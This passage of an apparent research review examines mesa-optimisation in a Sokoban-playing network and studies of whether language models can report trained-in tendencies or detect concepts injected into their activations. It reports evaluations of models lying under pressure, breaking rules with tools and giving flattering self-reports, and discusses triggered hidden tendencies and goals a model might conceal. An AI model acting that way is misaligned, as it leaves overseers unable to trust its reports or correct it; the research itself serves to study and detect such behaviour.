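If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should reduce performance more than erasing that of other channels. The researchers set each chosen channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activation from the previous observation alone, which removed anything stored over a longer period. This cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the 37 other channels. The difference in the number of channels explains only part of the gap, because erasing the memory of a random 37 path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

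They also wrote new values into channels to change the agent's move, using 10,000 moments from play. The table includes the earlier probes for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Cases in which the move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the grid | 99.7% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
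| Earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| Earlier agent probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect result in the first row is weak evidence of planning, because the final block reads the next move directly from those channels. The channels clearly improve on the probe for the agent, but barely do so for boxes, where the margins of error overlap. Even for the agent, the channels often fail, because they affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

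A third test used larger boards. The original network fails on one 40 × 40 level because its path values fade after 10 to 15 squares, which was far enough for the boards it trained on. If weak kernels cause the fading, stronger ones should fix it. According to the main text, multiplying the kernels by 1.4 let the network solve the level. According to the appendix, the factor was 1.2, and a network scaled by 1.4 got stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 board. The researchers scaled the kernels that update all the channels, because scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. The result supports their view that fading causes the failure, but it is weaker evidence that the path channels alone do the planning.

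Much of the network remains unexplained. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. The pattern of weights that extends a path is clear when they average many kernels, but in most individual kernels it is shifted or spread over an extra square or two. They can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan.

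They also trained four more networks from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, by how well each one predicted future moves. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels agreed with the hand-made ones with an F1 score of 73.7. With this method, they found path channels in all four new networks. The averaged kernels extended paths in the same way, and most of the networks had the same competition between directions. Training this design on Sokoban therefore probably leads to a similar algorithm regularly, though the researchers did not run the full set of ablations and interventions on the new networks.

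### What the network favours

The path channels also behave somewhat like a value function, which estimates how good each move is in a given position. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones. The kernels spread both along the paths, and the competition favours the strongest. The researchers could therefore ask whether this learned criterion matches the reward.

The network's preference between paths differs from what the scoring favours in at least one respect. The network loses 0.1 points for every move, so a short path is worth more than a long one. The researchers built a level with a path of 13 squares and a path of 7, and wrote both into the network's starting state with the last two squares missing from each. The network completed both and then chose the longer one, whose value was higher when it reached the target. When they left three squares missing from the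 long path and two from the short one, the network chose the short path. It favoured the path that was closer to completion, whatever its total length.

This difference is hard to see in ordinary play because paths grow by about one square at a time, so the shorter path usually connects first and is chosen. As in the example of the lamp and the button, two criteria lead to nearly the same behaviour in training, and the researchers had to intervene inside the network to tell them apart. The move penalty may still influence another part of the network. The researchers suspect that the final block estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate would depend on the length of the plan even though the choice between paths does not.

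### How an outside reader can mistake a goal

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, described a maze-solving program that shows how such a reading can go wrong. Its variable "my_utility" holds a function that favours long paths, but the programmer mistakenly assigned a function that finds the minimum to the variable "my_maximizer". Someone who relied on the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, when it takes the shortest.

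Filan asked Hubinger what this program's mesa-objective was. Hubinger answered that it was the negative of the function in "my_utility", because that is what the program actually maximises. He added that an interpretability tool could badly mislead its users if it revealed the names but not the implementation.

Researchers have to name the parts of a trained network themselves, and the sign of a channel's values can also mislead them. One of the Sokoban network's "box down" channels becomes strongly negative where the agent is going to push a box down, and the kernels that pass this value to the agent's channels have signs that make it positive. A researcher who assumed that high values always mark planned moves would read that channel backwards. Interventions catch such mistakes because writing in the wrong value produces the wrong move. The name "value function" has been tested much less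 than the channel names, and the evidence about path length comes from one specially built level.

### Transformers that fit a model as they read

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) use the term "mesa-optimisation" for something quite unlike planning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, they propose that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence creates a second learning algorithm inside its forward pass. As the items arrive, the network fits a small model to that sequence and uses it to predict the next one.

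They write Φ for the parameters of the small model, and L_t for an objective that measures how badly it fits the items so far. In its simplest form, a step of gradient descent on this objective would be

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_\Phi L_t(e_{1:t},\,\Phi_{t-1})$$

where e_{1:t} stands for the items up to time t, ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and a small model that predicts each number as Φ times the one before. The squared errors add up to (2 − Φ)² + (4 − 2Φ)² + (8 − 4Φ)², which is zero when Φ is 2, so the next prediction is 16. Φ exists only in the activations, and the network works it out afresh for every sequence. The weights θ, which contain the fitting procedure, stay the same.

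Von Oswald and colleagues show that simplified "linear" transformers can carry out this procedure for squared errors. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition under which training turns a one-layer linear transformer into a mesa-optimiser of this type. Without that condition, the trained network does not in general perform plain gradient descent. Even when it does, it recovers the true process behind the data only under a further condition. It is unknown whether these results hold for larger and more realistic transformers.

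### Do they meet the 2019 definition?

By definition, a mesa-optimiser has an internal search and an explicitly represented objective that scores the options. The Sokoban network meets the first requirement fairly well. It extends several partial paths at once, drops blocked ones and settles on one of the rest.

The second requirement is harder to judge. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, partly because a probe they had trained to find a plan's value had failed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* then described how paths compete and claimed that the network proves the existence of "agentic" mesa-optimisers, meaning ones that act towards a goal. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*,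 a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues about the same work, calls the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser but describes it as having only "sort of a value function".

That hedge seems right. The network represents how strongly it favours each direction at each square, but nobody has found a part that scores a whole plan. The network is a mesa-optimiser if values attached to squares are explicit enough, but its status is unproven if the definition requires a separate scoring rule. Bush and colleagues don't settle the matter, because their three criteria for planning don't require an explicit objective.

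The transformers' objective is easy to write down, and gradient descent counts as a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. But a network can compute the gradient of an error without computing the error itself, so it is debatable whether the transformers explicitly represent their objective. The objective also concerns only how well a small model fits a sequence. Taufeeque and his co-authors argue that this is not agentic behaviour, and such a network has no aim in the outside world that it could reveal or conceal.

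A network that falls outside the definition could still be harmful. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the definition covers processes that select from a set of options but leaves out control processes, such as a simple thermostat. It objects that this excludes much more powerful systems along with the bottle caps. A network could steer reliably towards an outcome without comparing any plans, and people would still want to know what that outcome was.

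### A model of the game, but no known model of itself

The Sokoban network uses part of a transition model, which specifies the result of each action. Its kernels reflect that pushing a box to the right moves it one square that way, and its negative values reflect that walls block movement.

Researchers have not found a comparable model of the network itself. None of the labelled channels represents a kernel or the network's goal. The network could not report such a model even if it had one, because its only outputs are a choice among four moves and an estimate of future reward. Researchers, by contrast, can describe its current plan, much of its mechanism and some of what it favours.

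The path channels represent the network's own future moves and also produce them, so this representation need not be self-knowledge. Similarly, a shopping list may predict exactly what someone will buy without describing the person who wrote it or why they want those things.

The agent also does something closer to self-monitoring. It sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans decoded at the start of these circles were less accurate than plans from the same point in other levels, with F1 scores of 51 and 68 respectively. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The network therefore behaves differently when its plan is unfinished, but this doesn't require it to represent the plan *as* unfinished, since path values that are still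 weak might simply fail to trigger a push.

Later layers of this network could read the current plan from the path channels, because the plan consists of activations. But being able to answer questions in words would not be enough for the network to explain its choices, because its tendency to favour whichever path connects first comes from how the kernels extend paths, and no known channel represents that tendency. To report it, the network would need a description stored by training, or would have to discover it by watching or simulating its own choices.

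## Can a language model say what goal its training gave it?

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can answer questions about its goal, but researchers have decoded much less of how it works, so they often have nothing to check its answers against. They therefore give a model a tendency they have chosen, such as a taste for gambles, by fine-tuning it on examples that show the tendency but never describe it. Then they ask the model about itself in a new conversation. The model can't have copied a correct answer from the examples, and it can't infer one from its past choices because the conversation doesn't contain any.

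A planted tendency is only a stand-in for a mesa-objective. Fine-tuning may make a model favour certain answers without creating an internal search guided by that tendency. Experimenters also tend to plant tendencies that have names, such as recklessness or caution. A model has read about these many times before fine-tuning, whereas a goal that formed over a long training run might match no ordinary word. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that many of the internal processes people want to understand did not come from fine-tuning.

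The stand-in also tends to omit the case that motivates the safety worry, in which a network learns something other than what its trainers rewarded. Suppose they train a model to prefer a 50% chance of a large prize to a small guaranteed prize, and it instead learns to pick whichever option mentions the bigger number. Like the button-seeking network, it behaves as they intended throughout. If it calls itself a risk-taker, they will wrongly mark the answer correct.

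### Choices that never name the tendency

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for this work. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that consistently chose the risky option, or consistently the safe one, across many invented scenarios, without labelling the options as risky or safe. The models could afterwards identify themselves as risky or safe. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code likewise stated that their code was insecure. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes and partly repeats the experiment on risky and safe choices.

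Plunkett and colleagues see two ways to explain these results. The models may have had introspective access to their tendencies, or training them to take risks may also have trained them to call themselves risk-takers.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of the settings on openly available models. They used Gemma 2 9B for risky choices, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B for insecure code and Gemma 2 27B for a game called Make Me Say. The game comes closest to a goal, because the model has to get its partner to say a secret word without saying the word itself. The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" or which of ten listed words the model wanted the user to say. With a large adapter, 100% of answers matched the trained tendency for risk, 82% for code, and 72% and 68%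 for the two secret words.

Their tables don't give the same models' rates before fine-tuning, which would help in judging the one-word questions. A partial substitute is a test that applied the change learned for risk to the questions about code, and vice versa. Between 10% and 22% of the answers then fitted, so the high rates probably don't come from the questions alone.

### Predicting itself better than another model can

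A model's correct report about itself could still be something that any well-informed observer would know. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if the model reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

The questions were about hypothetical behaviour. For example, the model might see the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of the reply it would give. If it would reply "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Asking for the whole reply would be too easy, since the model could ignore the question and complete the sentence. Other questions were about whether the reply would be an even number, or the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

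Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicting itself | Prediction by the other model |
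|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage appears in both directions, so it can't come from one model being better at prediction in general. More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

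In a further experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the questions asked a model about itself. If GPT-4o had been reciting a stored description of itself, it should have kept describing its old behaviour. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a model's self-reports can follow changes in its weights.

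The ability is narrow, though. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Training in self-prediction did not consistently help with other tests of self-knowledge.

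### Reporting a preference in numbers

Plunkett and colleagues planted preferences too detailed for a single word to describe. They took 100 characters and gave each one a type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in the same five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew an importance value at random between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

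$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here ω_i is the importance value of attribute i, and o_i is how much of that attribute option o has, rescaled so that attributes in different units, such as watts and feet, can be added.

One prompt asks the model to imagine it is Jason Bourne choosing a central vacuum system. The table's two options come from that prompt, but the ranges and importance values are invented for illustration.

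| Attribute | A | B | Range | (A − B) ÷ range | Importance value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 700 | −0.47 | −20 | 9.4 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 30 | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | −70 | −28.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 35 | 0.40 | 40 | 16.0 |
| Filtration efficiency (%) | 97 | 95 | 20 | 0.10 | 90 | 9.0 |

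The products add up to 11.4, which is positive, so this Bourne picks A. A shopper with common sense would want strong suction and little noise, and might have importance values of 80, −60, 40, 40 and 60. Those values give a total of −5.6, so that shopper would pick B. The planted values are random, so common sense doesn't help in guessing them.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 such choices for each character. The examples included the options and the choice but never the importance values. Doubling all five values would leave every choice the same, so the models could learn only the relative sizes of the values. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the importance values behind them. The estimates correlated strongly with the planted values, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

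In separate conversations, the models considered a decision and stated only how heavily they weighed each attribute. A perfect report in the example would be −20, 50, −70, 40 and 90. The stated weights correlated with those the models were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The same models without the fine-tuning had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out guesses from general knowledge. A correlation of 0.54 is modest, accounting for about 29% of the variation.

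Fine-tuning on correct reports for half of the characters improved the models' reports on the other half, where the correlations reached 0.74 and 0.75. The reports also improved on 100 new characters with no planted preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is harder to interpret, because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. For comparison, the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

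This design improves on the yes-or-no questions because Plunkett and colleagues compared the models' reports with the importance values the models were using, not the values the researchers had meant to plant. But the preferences belonged to characters the models were playing, so a correct report may be closer to knowing what a character wants than what the model itself pursues. The two models also learned from the same 5,000 choices and reported about equally well, so either could probably have reported the other's values. Anyone with the record of choices could also estimate the values by running the same regression as the researchers.

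### Correct reports without knowledge of the mechanism

A model can make any of these reports without knowing how its weights produce the tendency. The simplest explanation for Betley and colleagues' results is that fine-tuning pushes the activations in one direction, which changes both what the model chooses and how it describes itself.

The arithmetic of a small adapter shows how this can happen. Suppose that a layer of the original model turns an input x into Wx. An adapter of the smallest kind, called rank one, changes the result to

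$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(Ax)\,B$$

where α is a fixed scale, A is a row of trained numbers and B is a column of them. The product Ax is a single number. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add a larger or smaller multiple of the same vector B. Bozoukov and colleagues found that one such adapter, in a single layer, produced almost as many correct self-reports as a large adapter spread over the whole model. They then removed the adapter and added a fixed steering vector instead.

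| What the researchers added | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-one adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues had already reached this explanation with Gemma 3 12B. Their adapter had rank 64, so it could have added very different vectors for different inputs. They recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and almost all of them lay along one line. When they decoded the vector from the safety-trained model into tokens, the list included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

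They suggest that the original model already represents a concept such as risk and uses it for many purposes. Suppose that one part of the model scores the gamble by taking the product of a vector u₁ with the activations, and another part scores the word "risky" as a self-description with a vector u₂. Adding v to the activations changes the two scores by

$$\Delta s_{\text{choice}} = u_1 \cdot v, \qquad \Delta s_{\text{report}} = u_2 \cdot v$$

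If v points towards risk, both products are positive. The model gambles more and calls itself risky more often, though neither change causes the other. The additional layers in real models complicate this sum, but the steering experiments suggest it is roughly right. The model's self-report is grounded in the sense that removing v would change it, but it doesn't include which layer v came from or how v changes a choice.

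The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and Bozoukov and colleagues found that removing the code directions from the risk vectors left at least 92% of the reports about risk intact. So there is no sign that fine-tuning switches on a general self-reporting faculty. Still, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes an adapter that uses this linear structure to produce more coherent reports.

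A single push should work badly for a tendency that appears only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, but they scored lower than the original model on tests of whether they could report having such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results. The failure matters because people would especially want a model to disclose a goal that shows only in rare situations. Getting a model to disclose a goal is harder still when somebody has trained it to conceal that goal.

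Binder and colleagues' results need another explanation, because a constant push towards a concept would not give the second letter of "Fuji". They propose that the model simulates itself, working out the reply it would give in its earlier layers and extracting the letter in later ones. This would explain why the model had trouble with film reviews, which are too long to compute in a single forward pass. It would also explain why the model's predictions changed with its behaviour, since the simulation uses the model's current weights. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access to its own behaviour, but self-simulation doesn't meet their stricter standard of second-order computation.

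Simulation explains the importance values less well, since one imagined choice reveals little about five numbers. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on choices may also have taught the models to give accurate descriptions without introspection. The importance values would then be stored knowledge, like a fact about Macbeth. Changing the planted preferences after training and checking whether the reports changed to match would help distinguish these explanations.

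### Judgements about language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, planted nothing. They used a fact about a model that anyone with its weights can measure exactly, namely the probability it gives to a sentence. For two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, the model's direct preference is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

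If the two logarithms are −20 and −23, the difference is 3, so the model gives the first sentence about 20 times the probability of the second. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other, which they called ΔMeta.

They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. For every pair of models A and B, they measured how well A's answers matched B's direct preferences. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own preferences better than they match those of any other model, however similar. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers from which training started.

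The models judged grammar well by either measure, so they understood the questions. But their answers only weakly matched their own probabilities, with correlations that never exceeded 0.25, and matched those of a nearly identical model about equally well. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's preferences, and a model's answers had no extra power to predict its own preferences beyond this effect of similarity. A second experiment gave the same result when the models chose the next word in news articles, encyclopedia text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

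Comparing near-twins improves on Binder and colleagues' design. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and Song, Mahowald and Hu argue that this alone may be why one predicts itself better than the other does. But their own test has two weaknesses. The near-twins' preferences were so alike that a small advantage would have been hard to detect, and "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English, which a model can answer correctly without using its own probabilities.

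### Tendencies that nobody planted

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, behaved in nine evaluations. These covered behaviours such as giving in to a user's pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. The researchers then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways under different conditions. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted each model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlation between each type of prediction and the measured behaviour.

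| What the model received | Its answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, even though most of the measurable variation in the rule-breaking evaluations was specific to the model. Larger models predicted the behaviour of AI assistants better, but they were no better at identifying how they themselves differed. The only reliable effect of mentioning the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

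A model can't always describe a behaviour, even one that researchers deliberately trained into it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for stating the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5, having been close to zero to begin with. The model still had some access to what it had learned, because its own statements predicted which ingredients it would avoid more accurately than a probe did, but it failed when the researchers asked it to list the constraints. One possible reason is that an arbitrary set of forbidden ingredients has no ready-made description like "risky".

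### A benchmark with a positive result

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reached a more favourable conclusion without fine-tuning the models on questions about themselves. They separate two abilities. In policy introspection, a model computes some property of its own behaviour, f(π(a|s), s), where π(a|s) is the probability that it produces output a in situation s. In mechanistic introspection, the property, f(θ, π(a|s), s), also depends on the model's weights θ. One form of this is weight introspection, in which a model would identify its dominant mechanisms or predict how it would respond if someone disturbed them. They leave testing this ability to future work.

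The benchmark covers only behaviour. Models had to predict a particular word of their next reply, predict what they would decide about an ethical dilemma if they reasoned at length, and identify which of several prompts had produced a text they wrote. They also wrote clues to help another copy of themselves guess a secret word. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

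Some of the tasks are easier to pass without self-knowledge than they look. A model asked to predict the first word of its reply can simply start replying. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking for a letter instead. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the clues task, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

The dilemmas have a different problem, because GPT-5.2 may not have needed to know anything about its future self to predict its decisions. When it predicted the decision it would reach after reasoning, its prediction was closer to that decision than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues traced a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to attention that spread more widely over the text, which they suppose leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking GPT-5.2 for a prediction may have made it think more carefully about the dilemma.

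### Do differences of task explain the conflict?

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Models do best when they could find the answer with a short simulation, as with the second letter of a reply, or when the tendency researchers trained into them matches a familiar concept. They do badly when the answer depends on a long output or on behaviour across many situations. The studies agree where they overlap. Binder and colleagues found that Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to pushback. Two years later, Blandfort and Pawar found a similar result on pushback across twelve models.

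The results seem to differ more for preferences that nobody planted. Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 and 0.46 before any practice in reporting, while Blandfort and Pawar found 0.04 from a description alone. But Plunkett and colleagues did not ask a second model to guess those preferences, and it might have done equally well using common sense. Their stronger evidence comes from the random importance values, which a model could not guess that way.

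Differences between the tasks don't fully explain the results. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no advantage in choosing the next word, which is about as short as a task can be, whereas Binder and colleagues found a large one for the letters of a short reply. Fine-tuning may account for this, since Binder's models had thousands of examples of how to turn a simulated reply into an answer. The choice of which models to compare may also account for it. Running Binder's test on two nearly identical models, each trained to predict the other, would show how much of the advantage is specific to the individual model and how much is shared by any model built like it.

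## Can a language model detect its own internal states?

Reports about a model's current state are harder to check than reports about a planted tendency, because researchers rarely know what the model's activations represent. Concept injection avoids this problem by adding a known concept to the activations and then asking the model whether it notices anything. The text is the same with or without the injection, so the model can't detect the injection by reading it.

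### How concept injection works

Lindsey built steering vectors for 50 words. For "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words in the same prompt, leaving a vector for whatever was particular to bread. In a new conversation, he added a multiple of that vector to the residual stream:

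$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here a_bread is the recorded activation, ā is the average for other words, h is the activation in the new conversation and α is the strength of the injection. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (4, 1) for bread and (1, 1) on average for other words. The vector would be (3, 0), and an injection of strength 2 would turn an activation of (2, 5) into (8, 5). Later layers then compute with the altered numbers.

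Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply. Another language model grades the reply, which succeeds if it is coherent and claims to detect a thought before naming the right concept. The claim must come first because the model could otherwise infer the injection from an odd word it had already written.

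Detection and naming need separate scores. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model recognises anything, so a correct name may be a direct effect of the injection. A correct "yes" is harder to explain this way, because the vector has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues therefore use four rates.

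| Rate | Share of trials in which the model... |
|---|---|
| Detection | claims to notice something, when there is an injection |
| False positive | claims to notice something, when there is none |
| Introspection | claims to notice something and names the concept, when there is an injection |
| Forced identification | names the concept after researchers have written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for it |

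### What the Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models Lindsey tested. They detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting, which was an injection strength of 2 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. That result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is still well below 20%.

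To test whether injections simply make a model say "yes" more often, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no". The number of "yes" answers didn't rise. The model might also have claimed a detection because doing so let it talk about the concept. But when the prompt let it talk about any concept after answering "no", it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

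Most trials failed. The model usually didn't report weak injections, while very strong ones dominated its reply. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The explanation in the prompt also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

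In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This is his most direct evidence about plans and intentions, though the intention was still artificial.

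### How an injection becomes a "yes"

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using 500 concepts. At their usual setting, the model detected about 39% of injections with no false positives.

The researchers analysed the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate a block using more interpretable features. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, respond to injections in particular directions. Together they suppress the gates, which weakens the default "No" and allows the model to answer "Yes". Interventions supported this account. When the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their values from a run without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to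 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into one without, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

Resetting the gates had much less effect on forced identification, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming the concept therefore depends largely on other parts of the network.

The mechanism also isn't a simple push towards "yes". If an injection worked only by moving the activations along one fixed direction, a vector and its opposite would have opposite effects, so at most one could trigger a detection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected often, subtracted each concept's vector from the other's, and injected both results separately. In 23.3% of these pairs, both injections triggered a detection.

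Gemma could detect far more than it normally reported. Language models learn during training to refuse some requests, and a single direction in their activations largely controls whether they refuse. Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training had taught Gemma to deny having thoughts, so they removed this direction.

| Gemma 3 27B at strength 2 | Detection | Detection and correct name | False positives |
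|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The original model's detection rate is low here because the experiment used half the usual strength, since the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Detection rose by 53 points and false positives by 7. A general willingness to claim thoughts would have raised both by similar amounts, so most of the gain came from information that the model had but was not reporting. In a separate experiment, training one permanent steering vector on the detection task raised detection of new concepts by about 75 points without adding false positives.

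The models could detect injections only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published a checkpoint from each stage, false positives fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone didn't have this effect.

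### Detecting an anomaly without its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something is wrong but not what it is. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect something in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

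The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. About 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The models guessed common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas a model that had partly recognised "volcanoes" might be expected to guess "mountains" or "fire".

When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at middle and late layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names took about 43 words on average for injections at one layer. This is consistent with the model detecting a disturbance at once but naming the concept only if continued steering pushes the word into its reply. It also agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that detection and naming depend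 largely on different mechanisms. Lindsey had earlier found similar evidence: at a suitable strength, reversed concept vectors triggered detections about as often as normal ones, but the words the model then named followed no pattern.

Some of the detections are doubtful. Lederman and Mahowald injected thoughts into Qwen and asked whether a *different* model had received one, which Qwen could not know. For injections at many layers, it said "yes" as often as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it said "yes" clearly more often about itself, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. It also agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detections in small models.

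In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between claims about the model itself and claims about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that the prompt about another model was also longer, and that a prompt of similar length about the model itself lowered its detection rate just as much. They still think the models can detect injections, because the rates for impossible claims stayed below those for real injections at the layers where the models did best.

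### Injections and suggestive prompts

On every trial where Lindsey changed the model's activations, the model's state was also unusual, so the model could succeed just by detecting that *something* was odd. To separate detecting a change to the activations from detecting an unusual state, Singh and colleagues added trials where they left the activations alone but told the model, in a "gaslight" prompt, that it was obsessed with a concept and couldn't stop thinking about it.

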